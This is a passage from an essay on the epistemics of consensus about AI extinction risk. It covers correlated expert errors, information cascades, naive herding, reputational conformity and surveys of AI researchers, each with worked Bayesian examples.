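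The same ceiling applies to experts who state the probability of an event. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that the evidence from a large group of equally good experts approaches 1/r times the evidence from one of them. This allows a better estimate of what the seven items that Scher and colleagues cite as signs of a consensus are worth. If the items were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would raise a reader's confidence from 10 percent to more than 99. If their correlation is 0.5, they are worth 1.75 independent items. The combined ratio is then 3 to the power 1.75, or about 6.8, and confidence rises from 10 percent to 43. At that correlation, no number of such items could take the reader past 50 percent.

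### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all sources are equally precise, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Clemen and Winkler thought the bell curve would often be a reasonable approximation. It would be a bad one for experts who usually err separately but share a blind spot about unprecedented events. If the sources differ greatly in precision, it may be better to use only the most precise one than to average them all.

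Equal correlation is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions, because real opinions come in clusters. The ceiling of 1/r holds only if each new source is as correlated with the existing sources as they are with one another. If the 2,778 researchers have a correlation of 0.1, adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of theirs raises the effective number by 1, as much as the last 2,700 researchers added between them. If public concern about AI contained even a few such outsiders, it could matter more than another thousand researchers.

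Correlation weakens the evidence from unanimous votes even more. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one question in twenty million. With an underlying correlation of 0.2, that rises to one in 2,000, and with 0.5 it rises to one in 66.

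### Why nobody knows r for a one-off question

Measuring the correlation between judges' errors takes many questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000. Nine AI models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independence. On a second set of questions, the best single model got 84 percent right, while the majority vote of all nine got 78 percent.

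Kohli estimates that human judges do better, with ten of them worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But the human majority also supplied the answer key, which may make the human judges look better than they are.

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) measured correlations among human experts too. They used panels of specialists who had estimated quantities with known true values, and checked whether the members tended to err on the same side. Eight experts on how pollutants disperse had an average correlation of 0.55, and five property investment managers had one of 0.32. By the formula, the eight were worth about 1.6 independent experts and the five about 2.2, so the smaller panel was more informative if the members of both panels were equally good.

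Kallen and Cooke could reject independence for only about half of their panels, and they thought many people would have expected more dependence. They also noticed that these tended to be the panels with many test questions. Some of the other panels may have been just as dependent but had too few questions to reveal it.

None of this is possible for the risk claim, because nobody has a record of how AI experts erred on a large set of past questions about human extinction. Their record on questions that do get settled, such as when a model will pass a certain test, may reveal little about the errors they share on this one. Kallen and Cooke say that even in ordinary applications the person who combines the estimates usually doesn't know how dependent the experts are.

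The remaining option is to guess the correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments comparing six ways of eliciting a correlation, and found that asking experts for the number directly was more accurate than the other methods. Even a rough guess is useful. If r is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, a crowd of similar experts, however large, is worth at most ten independent ones, and perhaps at most two.

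### When dependence helps

Correlations can also be negative, as with Barnett's students who have complementary skills. At r = −0.2, the formula makes two sources worth 2.5 independent ones. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes a less obvious exception. Two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, examine a plane crash that has a 50 percent chance of being sabotage. Each is wrong 20 percent of the time when working alone. In one version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that this halves her error rate to 10 percent if Campbell is right and doubles it to 40 percent if Campbell is wrong. The table shows how confident a reader of the reports should be that the crash was sabotage.

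| Reports the reader has seen | Bailey worked alone | Bailey saw Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey: sabotage; Campbell: no sabotage | 50% | 60% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |

In the first row, Bailey's report is better because it draws on Campbell's work as well as her own. Campbell is right 80 percent of the time, and in those cases Bailey is right 90 percent of the time. In the 20 percent of cases where Campbell is wrong, Bailey is still right 60 percent of the time. Overall, Bailey is right 72 + 12 = 84 percent of the time.

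In the second row, Bailey knew what Campbell had found and rejected it. If there was sabotage, Campbell missed it and Bailey resisted the error, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If there was none, Campbell was right and Bailey went wrong despite the help, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The odds are 12 to 8 in Bailey's favour. The usual preference for independence is correct only when the reports agree.

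These results depend on how suggestible Bailey is, and Pilditch and colleagues say that how much to adjust is an open question. If a wrong report from Campbell raised Bailey's error rate to 70 percent instead of 40, her dissent would leave sabotage at only 43 percent, and the reader would do better to side with Campbell. They also asked 200 people to estimate the two error rates. The median answers were 15 and 36 percent, which would lower the figures of 84 and 60 percent to about 81 and 52. So the advantage is real but may often be small. In *Dependencies in evidential reports* (2020), Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues later proved that, under suitable assumptions, dependence gives more support whenever a report is missing or the reports conflict.

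In the debate about AI, a computer scientist who has studied the warnings and still rejects them is in the same position as Bailey in the case of conflicting reports. The scientist's rejection should count for more than that of somebody who never read the warnings, provided that good arguments usually change the scientist's mind. The same holds for a worried scientist who has studied the arguments against worrying.

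A different exception arises when nobody knows whether a source is reliable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that two positive results from one measuring device can sometimes be better evidence than one result from each of two devices. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes their model, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one gives results unrelated to it. Suppose that each device has only a 10 percent chance of being reliable, and that unreliable devices randomly give positive results 20 percent of the time. Positive results from two separate devices then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Two from the same device have a ratio of about 3.8, because an unreliable device would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition suggests that the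 device is reliable.

This argument doesn't extend to a pundit who gives the same warning every week, because an unreliable pundit repeats the same answer instead of producing a new random one each time, as an unreliable device does.

### Testimony that passes through many people

A single correlation can't show why sources agree. Three doctors with the same diagnosis may have read the same test results, talked to one another, or attended the same poor medical school. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado point out in *The problem of dependency* (2025) that each of these could produce the same correlation but should lead to different conclusions. Bayesian networks represent each case differently. They are arrow diagrams like Dietrich and Spiekermann's, but each item also has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' states.

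Their main example is about a storm that starts out with a 50 percent chance of happening. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, both say it is coming, and each is passing on a weather forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The friends sometimes misreport what they heard, so Alex's word alone makes a storm 68 percent likely. If Jessie heard a separate forecast, her agreement raises that to 82 percent. If both heard the same forecast, it rises only to 76 percent. Even a thousand more friends who had heard that same forecast could not raise it above 80 percent, because they could only confirm what the forecast was.

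Pilditch and colleagues then add Danny, who has spoken to both friends and is the only person the reader hears from. The network needs a table of how often Danny says "storm" after hearing it from both friends, one or neither, and they enter 70, 50 and 30 percent. With these figures, Danny's word is worth the same whether his friends shared one forecast or heard two separate ones. They argue that the network can't be used to work out how Danny's report should reflect that difference, because someone has to put the answer into his table first. The table also describes what Danny does with what he hears, not what he ought to do. They conclude that present methods can't be scaled up to social networks, even in principle.

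The example is less general than they suggest. The difference vanishes because each friend who says "storm" raises Danny's chance of saying it by the same 20 points. If Danny instead says "storm" only when both friends do, the same table for Danny gives 76 percent for a shared forecast and 82 percent for separate ones. An outsider who knows how Danny responds to his friends can therefore still judge how much weight to give his word. But the network can't be used to work out how Danny should have responded, and nobody has a table for each of the millions of people who pass on claims about AI.

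Pilditch and colleagues also list more familiar obstacles. People rarely know who else their sources have been talking to. The calculations become unmanageable as a network grows, and the largest online networks have billions of members. The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form loops, but people who talk to each other influence each other. For these reasons, simulations of Bayesian reasoners in social networks usually treat everyone's sources as independent, which leads the simulated people to count evidence twice and become too confident.

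Pilditch and colleagues offer partial remedies. Societies could consider the risks of dependence when deciding how large and dense online networks should become. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, may resist herding somewhat, because anyone with strong contrary information has a reason to bet a lot of money on it. They are less promising for the risk claim, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

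Speakers can also say where a claim came from. Someone who hears from Sue, Janice and Steve that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 pm will realise there was one sighting. If all three say only that "someone saw a bear", the listener could easily think there were three. Most answers to opinion polls about AI are similarly vague. They record that a person is concerned, but not what that person heard or from whom.

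## Information cascades

Someone who knows that other people are concerned, but not why, can still reasonably treat their concern as evidence. Economists have shown that a large population can reason this way without anyone making a mistake and still learn almost nothing. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this outcome an information cascade, a sequence in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own private signals. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion the same year, using a model in which people look for the one correct option among infinitely many and some have no signal.

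### Why Carol ignores her own evidence

Suppose people decide one after another whether to accept or dismiss a warning that is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has a private signal that is correct 70 percent of the time, and the signals are independent of one another given whether the warning is right. Each person sees earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Everyone uses Bayes' rule, cares only about being right, and tosses a coin if the two options look equally good. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

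1. Ann has nothing to go on except her signal. She accepts the warning if the signal is favourable and dismisses it otherwise, so anyone who sees her choice can work out her signal.
2. Bob sees that Ann accepted. If his own signal is favourable too, he accepts. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that both of them accepted. If the warning is right, this had a probability of 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it is wrong, the probability was 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The likelihood ratio is about 3.05.
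4. Suppose Carol's own signal is unfavourable, which has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The product of the two ratios is 1.31, so she should be 57 percent confident that the warning is right. She accepts it, against her own evidence.

Carol would have accepted the warning whichever signal she had, so nobody can tell from her choice which one it was. Dan, who comes next, therefore faces the same problem as Carol and solves it the same way, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both dismissed the warning, everyone after them would have dismissed it too. If they had made different choices, Carol would have known that their signals cancelled out, and she would have been in Ann's position.

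If the warning is right, Ann and Bob start a correct cascade 59.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 19.5 percent of the time. The other 21 percent of the time they disagree, and the next two people have the same chances. The chance that no cascade has begun is about 4 percent after four people and 0.04 percent after ten. In the long run, about 75 percent of cascades are correct (59.5 out of every 79).

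A thousand people who all accept the warning therefore provide a likelihood ratio of about 3, little more than the 2.3 from a single signal. After seeing such a crowd, the reader in the earlier examples would go from 10 percent confidence to only 25 percent. If nine people had instead pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right 90 percent of the time, and 101 people more than 99.99 percent of the time.

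| Accuracy of each signal | Share of cascades that are correct | Likelihood ratio for one signal | Likelihood ratio for the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 86% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 94% | 9 | 15.5 |

If p is the accuracy of each signal, the crowd's ratio is (1 + p)/(2 − p) times that of one signal, a factor that is always below 2. The ratio is a little higher if Bob breaks ties by following his own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two matching choices then reveal two matching signals, so the crowd's ratio becomes 5.4, which is still only two people's worth of evidence, and 84 percent of cascades are correct.

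The ceiling resembles the one that correlated errors impose on a survey, but it has a different cause. All thousand signals are independent, with no shared source or blind spot, and together they would settle the question. But from Carol onwards, people's choices no longer reveal their signals.

The ratio of 3 also applies only to someone who has not yet counted Ann and Bob. For someone who has, everyone from Carol onwards has a ratio of exactly 1, as does a public that only follows the experts.

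A belief that spreads by cascade can still be true. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that very few people have carefully examined the evidence that the earth is round; most accept it because others do.

### When choices reveal more

The model is deliberately simple, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI. One is that people have only two options. If Ann could announce a probability, she would say 70 percent. Bob would then say 84 percent if his signal agreed with hers and 50 percent if it didn't, so Carol could work out both signals. People later in the queue would be almost certain of the truth. So a scientist who gives a probability of catastrophe tells listeners more than one who signs a one-sentence statement, and a poll that records only whether people are "concerned" misses much of what they know.

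More options don't always prevent cascades. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a scale that stops at three quarters. Once the evidence from earlier choices is strong enough, everyone picks the top of the scale whatever their own signal, which starts a cascade. An attractive middle option can also draw people in before they have made much use of their own information. In Banerjee's model, wrong cascades occur even with infinitely many options, because a near miss earns nothing, so people copy a choice exactly instead of adjusting it.

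People can also explain their choices. If Ann and Bob showed Carol their signals as well as their choices, and everyone after them did the same, a long enough run of contrary signals would change everyone's mind. A researcher who publishes test results shares something like a signal, while one who writes only "I am worried" shares just a choice. According to the review, people often leave out some of their reasons, especially those they got from others, and wrong cascades can still form and last forever when they do. Seeing one predecessor's signal is much like having a better signal of one's own, which, as the table above shows, makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

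### Who speaks first

In the model, people make their choices in a fixed order. If they could choose when to speak, those with the best information would have the least to gain from waiting, so they would tend to go first. This is the worst order for everyone else. Suppose everyone knows that Ann is right 71 percent of the time and that the others are right 70 percent of the time. Bob will copy her even if his own signal conflicts with her choice, and so will everyone after him, so the queue ends up right 71 percent of the time. If Ann were right only 69 percent of the time, Bob would follow his own signal instead, and the queue would end up right about 80 percent of the time.

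The review also covers a 1997 model by Jianbo Zhang in which people know how accurate their own signals are but not how accurate anyone else's are. Everyone waits at first. As soon as the best-informed person acts, the rest immediately do the same, so the whole crowd's choice depends on one signal. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

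Public debate about AI has had no rule that experts speak last. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement before most of the public had an opinion. Anyone who formed a view after that probably knew theirs. Later agreement with the two scientists is therefore less informative than if they had spoken last, though this doesn't make them less reliable.

### People with very strong evidence

A cascade ends once someone has a signal strong enough to outweigh it. In the 70 percent example, anyone whose signal is right more than about 75 percent of the time should trust it over the crowd. A latecomer with a signal against the warning that is right 95 percent of the time would be 86 percent confident that the warning was wrong, even after seeing a thousand people accept it.

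When someone goes against a large crowd, those who follow can infer that this person probably had strong evidence, and they may reasonably give that one choice more weight than hundreds of earlier ones. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that, with two possible states of the world, the crowd is certain to end up right if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be.

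If very strong signals are extremely rare, though, the wait for one can be so long that, as the review says, nobody could tell slow learning from none. It is also hard to say what would count as such a strong signal about human extinction. A researcher might find a decisive flaw in the main argument for the risk claim, or watch a system do something that the argument's critics had ruled out. But either discovery would help others only if they could see that the researcher had acted on unusually good evidence, and outsiders often can't tell this from stubbornness.

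### When nobody sees the people who shrug

Ann, Bob and Carol see everyone who dismisses the warning as well as everyone who accepts it. Online, people see alarmed posts but usually don't see the readers who were indifferent and scrolled past. Antonio Guarino, Heike Harmgart and Steffen Huck modelled a similar situation in 2011, in which people see how many others have adopted something but not how many have declined, and don't know their own place in the queue. A cascade can then form only on adoption. In a large population, such a cascade is almost certain whether or not adoption is correct, so the likelihood ratio for a visible crowd of adopters approaches 1.

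This result depends on people not knowing how late they arrived. In a later model by Helios Herrera and Johannes Hörner, people have some idea of when they arrived, so a latecomer who sees few adopters can infer that many others have declined, and cascades can form toward either adopting or declining. Opinion polls provide some of this missing information because they also count people who are not worried. In this respect, a poll is better evidence than a petition or a post with a hundred million views, even if most respondents are relying only on the experts' word.

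### Why small news can end a large cascade

A cascade doesn't get stronger as it gets longer. Suppose a thousand people have accepted the warning, and then a public report appears that counts against it and is right only 60 percent of the time. If the next person's own signal is also unfavourable, they multiply the odds of 3.05 by 0.43 for the signal and by 0.67 for the report. This gives odds of 0.87, or 47 percent confidence in the warning, so they dismiss the warning. The result would be the same if a million people had accepted it, since only Ann's and Bob's choices carried information.

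The report ends the cascade, but people with favourable signals still accept the warning. Because people's choices depend on their own signals again, observers can start learning from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public news helps if signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without any, the crowd is in a correct cascade by the thousandth person 81 percent of the time. With an average of one public signal over that period, no more accurate than a private one, the figure rises to 86 percent, and with ten it rises to 98 percent.

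A public report released before anyone has made a choice can do harm. If it is slightly more accurate than a private signal, everyone would follow it from the start, and later choices would add no information.

Even the suspicion that circumstances have changed can shift a crowd. In another of their examples, signals are right 90 percent of the time, and the correct choice has a 5 percent chance of switching after a hundred people have chosen. The crowd's behaviour then has a more than 9 percent chance of switching. People know that the old consensus rested on very little evidence, so once they have a reason to reconsider, a few misleading signals are enough to start a new one.

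Public opinion about AI could be especially prone to such swings, since new models give people frequent reasons to think things have changed. A sudden rise or fall in concern after a new release would then be weak evidence of how dangerous the release was.

### What people do in the laboratory

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with real people. An urn held either two light balls and one dark or two dark and one light. Participants in groups of six took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back, and announce which mix they thought the urn held. They heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the earlier draws, and they earned money for being right. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses gave participants a reason to follow others regardless of their own draw, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds. Some cascades settled on the wrong mix. Hung and Plott later replicated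 the effect in *Information Cascades* (2001).

A run of identical guesses does not prove a cascade, since everybody may have drawn the same colour. In a cascade, people would have made the same guess after a different draw. To test for this, Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices. This information is rarely available outside the laboratory.

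People follow others less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments, covering 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants according to Hanson's *The Wisdom Of Others*. A person who wants to be right should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants stuck with their own signal.

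The true effect is probably smaller than that. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that analysis, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that it worked out the best choice from how often signals happened to be right in the experiments, but participants knew only the true probabilities. The two can differ a lot in a small sample, so a participant who reasoned correctly could appear to have made a mistake. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors used the true probabilities and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions.

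| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which half of participants abandon it | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others was better | 44% | 60% |

Participants in these situations earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid. When their own signal was the better guide, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and earned 93 percent. So people lean too heavily on their own information, but at a modest cost.

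People who trust their own information too much benefit everyone who comes later. If Bob is overconfident, he follows his own signal when it conflicts with Ann's choice instead of tossing a coin, and that alone raises the share of correct cascades from 75 to 84 percent. If the first ten people were all so overconfident that they ignored one another, observers would learn ten signals. Hanson suggests that people behave this way because copying others makes them look unsure of their own judgment.

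It is doubtful that this applies fully to AI. Every participant in these experiments drew a ball, so they all had private information. Most people have no comparable evidence about whether humans could lose control of advanced AI systems. If few people in a crowd have evidence of their own, a tendency to trust it can't make the crowd more informative.

### Followers who count everyone

Carol understands that Bob has seen Ann's choice, but many people may not think this through. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a shopper who sees a popular new product and assumes that every buyer had an independent reason to like it, even though many bought it because it was popular. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, work out what happens if everyone reasons like this shopper.

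The effect is easiest to see when people announce probabilities, which should prevent cascades entirely. Suppose again that each private signal is right 70 percent of the time, and that each person adds up the evidence in all earlier announcements as if it were independent. Bob's announcement already includes Ann's signal, so Carol counts Ann's signal twice. Dan counts it four times, once each from Ann's and Bob's announcements and twice from Carol's. The count doubles with each new person. The tenth person counts Ann's signal 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine people's signals combined.

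The table shows a queue in which the first two signals are favourable and the next four are unfavourable.

| Person | Signal | Announcement if everyone reasons correctly | Announcement if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Favourable | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | Unfavourable | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | Unfavourable | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | Unfavourable | 16% | 99.9999% |

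By the sixth person, the evidence is two to one against the warning, but the naive group is almost certain the warning is right. Eyster and Rabin prove that naive followers can settle on a wrong answer, and become fully confident in it, even with information so rich that rational people never would. This is correlation neglect, treating reports with a common origin as separate evidence, and it makes a crowd's belief much harder to change. One contrary report can end a rational cascade because its members know how little evidence it rests on, but the same report would barely lower the confidence of the sixth person in the table.

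Small errors in judging how many people are following others may be harmless. In a model by Aislinn Bohren, some people see earlier choices and others don't, and nobody knows which are which. If people's estimate of the share who see earlier choices is roughly right, those who learn from others still end up choosing correctly. They risk settling on the wrong choice if they severely underestimate that share.

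It is a mistake to count a thousand worried poll respondents as a thousand independent judgments, even if every respondent reasoned perfectly, because they may have based their worry partly on other people's.

### Agreement for the sake of reputation

In a reputational cascade, people voice the prevailing view to protect their standing, without necessarily changing their private beliefs. In *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, Neill (2005) cites the economist Timur Kuran's term for this, "preference falsification", and a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which investment managers copy other managers even when they expect to make more money by not doing so. Neill adds that where the penalties for disagreement are mild, people tend to respond to the size of the majority. Someone might defy a majority of 60 percent but go along with one of 95 percent, so conformity usually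 remains incomplete. Hung and Plott also ran a version of the urn experiment that rewarded conformity and observed substantial cascades.

In an invented example, 70 percent of people privately believe a warning if it is right and 30 percent believe it if it is wrong. If everyone is sincere, a person is 2.3 times as likely to express concern if the warning is right as if it is wrong. If social pressure leads half of those who don't believe the warning to say that they do, the probabilities of stated concern become 0.85 and 0.65, and the ratio falls to 1.3. If nine in ten of them pretend, the ratio falls to 1.04. Open dismissal is then stronger evidence than stated concern. It is still 2.3 times as likely if the warning is wrong as if it is right, because nobody in the example has a reason to fake it.

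A large poll could distinguish 85 percent from 65 percent, but readers could use the difference to judge the warning only if they knew what share of doubters were pretending. Otherwise, 85 percent could mean that the warning is right and half of the doubters are pretending, or that it is wrong and nearly four in five are.

Pressure can also keep people from voicing concern, as the Center for AI Safety thought it did among experts. If that pressure lifts, people who have been worried for years may all speak up within weeks, without having learned anything new about AI. This would look like a cascade, but it would be much better evidence because people had formed their opinions separately. A burst of public statements, such as the endorsements of September 2026, could be a cascade, a release of existing concern, or a mixture of the two.

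### Telling the explanations apart

People may also agree because they have all seen the same evidence, without anyone copying or pretending to agree. The table lists what an observer would expect to see under each explanation. It leaves out availability cascades, which depend mostly on news coverage and make a risk easy to call to mind through repetition.

| What to look at | Information cascade | Reputational cascade | Shared evidence |
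|---|---|---|---|
| Private beliefs | Match public statements, with modest confidence | Often differ from public statements | Match public statements, as confident as the evidence allows |
| Reasons people give | Mostly that others are worried | Approved phrases, with little detail | The evidence itself |
| Answers given anonymously | About the same | Noticeably different | About the same |
| People who don't know what others think | Divided, according to their own signals | Divided, according to their own beliefs | Agree if they have seen the evidence |
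| Separate communities | May settle on opposite views | May settle on opposite views | Reach similar views |
| Modest contrary news | Can end the agreement | Has little visible effect | Shifts opinion slightly |

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare tonsillectomy rates across separate communities. For decades doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, with no controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and differences in medical opinion were the only explanation anyone could find. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. If doctors had been responding to shared evidence, the rates should have been much closer.

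The comparison can't show which kind of cascade it was. Surgeons who stopped operating might have feared their colleagues' disapproval more than they doubted their colleagues' judgment. Differences between countries would also be less informative for AI, because people in different countries have different experiences of technology and different reasons to trust the companies and governments that control it.

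Naive followers complicate the last row. They can become so confident that contrary news barely affects them, so they would keep agreeing even after reports that should have ended an information cascade. If concern about AI persists through a run of reassuring test results, the public may have good evidence of danger, people may be afraid to change their stated position, or they may have counted the same few warnings many times.

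## Agreement among AI experts in surveys

In the urn experiments, every participant had drawn a ball, so even a wrong cascade began with real information. Public concern about AI can confirm expert worry only if it is likewise based on a body of expert judgement. Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe in surveys, but it is harder to tell how many of their judgements are independent, because they read many of the same papers, saw the same headlines and answered identically worded questions.

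### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the best-known answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found about 20,000 email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent among working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part and did not mention risk in the invitation.

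Nearly all participants answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording differed only in what might cause this outcome and when.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
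| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. Someone who reads that researchers put the risk at 5 percent, and elsewhere that they put it at 16 percent, may be seeing the median and the mean of the same 1,321 answers.

The second row is odd because people who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be the likelier of the two. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a smaller survey in 2022 found a gap in the same direction. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

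About 68 percent of these researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 asked how far people's concerns about future AI stem from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### An answer that hardly moved

The 2022 survey had asked two of the three questions in the same words. In the fourteen months between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the news widely covered two open letters about the dangers of AI, including the extinction statement. If researchers took their opinions from the news, their estimates should have risen. The median for the first question stayed at 5 percent, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. For the question about control, the median stayed at 10 percent and the mean fell slightly. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level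 AI, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

Grace (2025), who organised the surveys, adds in *FAQ* that the median for such outcomes was already the same in 2016. The researchers' typical estimate therefore predates the extinction statement by at least seven years and can't have come from it. This is some of the best available evidence that expert worry did not begin with the campaign that spread it.

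However, an answer that never changes may not depend on the evidence. Over the same fourteen months, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their estimate of the risk of extinction stayed the same. Perhaps they thought that growing attention to safety had offset the faster progress. Or perhaps "5 percent" is just what people say when something seems unlikely but they can't rule it out. If they would give that answer whatever the evidence, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

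### Who chooses to answer

An older survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity if it ever existed (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They drew the first two groups from conferences they had organised or hosted.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
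|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall figure was 18 percent, but 115 of the 170 responses came from their own conferences, and the other two groups averaged only about 7 percent. The difference doesn't show which groups were right, because people who attend a conference on general AI may have thought harder about where it leads, or they may attend because they already expect dramatic consequences.

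Some people also select themselves out of a survey by refusing to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the first conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to show how those who refused differed from those who answered.

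The survey's invitation letter said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Altman recommended the book in 2015, so a reader who counts the survey and Altman's worry as separate evidence may be counting part of the survey twice.

Grace argues that self-selection had little effect on the 2023 median. Recipients didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that most groups responded at similar rates. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

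Her strongest argument concerns researchers who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it, yet the median in this group was also 5 percent.

This makes it hard to believe that activists produced the median. The survey illustrated "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this". Someone who chose that option was not repeating a campaign slogan, but probably had no settled judgement before being asked for a number. The 2,778 responses therefore contain far fewer than 2,778 considered opinions, even before allowing for what the researchers have in common. Those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers, which could be because the arguments are good or because worried people spend more time on them.

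### An audience that chose the topic

Self-selection was much stronger at an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares report how 89 audience members answered a version of the first question from the 2023 survey. Before the talk, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may account for some of the difference. But the main reason is probably that people who expect AI to kill everyone are more likely to attend a talk on that book.

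The mean estimate rose to 56.9 percent after a short talk, a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This ratio compares the hypothesis that the event tended to push the audience's estimates up with the hypothesis that it was equally likely to push them either way, so it does not measure how strongly the rise supports the risk claim. To treat the rise as evidence about AI, a reader would need to know how far the same people would have moved after an equally skilful talk in favour of a mistaken claim.

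The rise in newcomers' estimates is a reason for caution. Before the event, people's estimates did not depend noticeably on how much they already knew about the arguments. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. If the newcomers had only been catching up with the evidence, their estimates should have ended up close to those of the well-informed. The groups are small, though, and some people may have felt that a higher number was expected after the event.

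### Does asking for a probability shape the answer?

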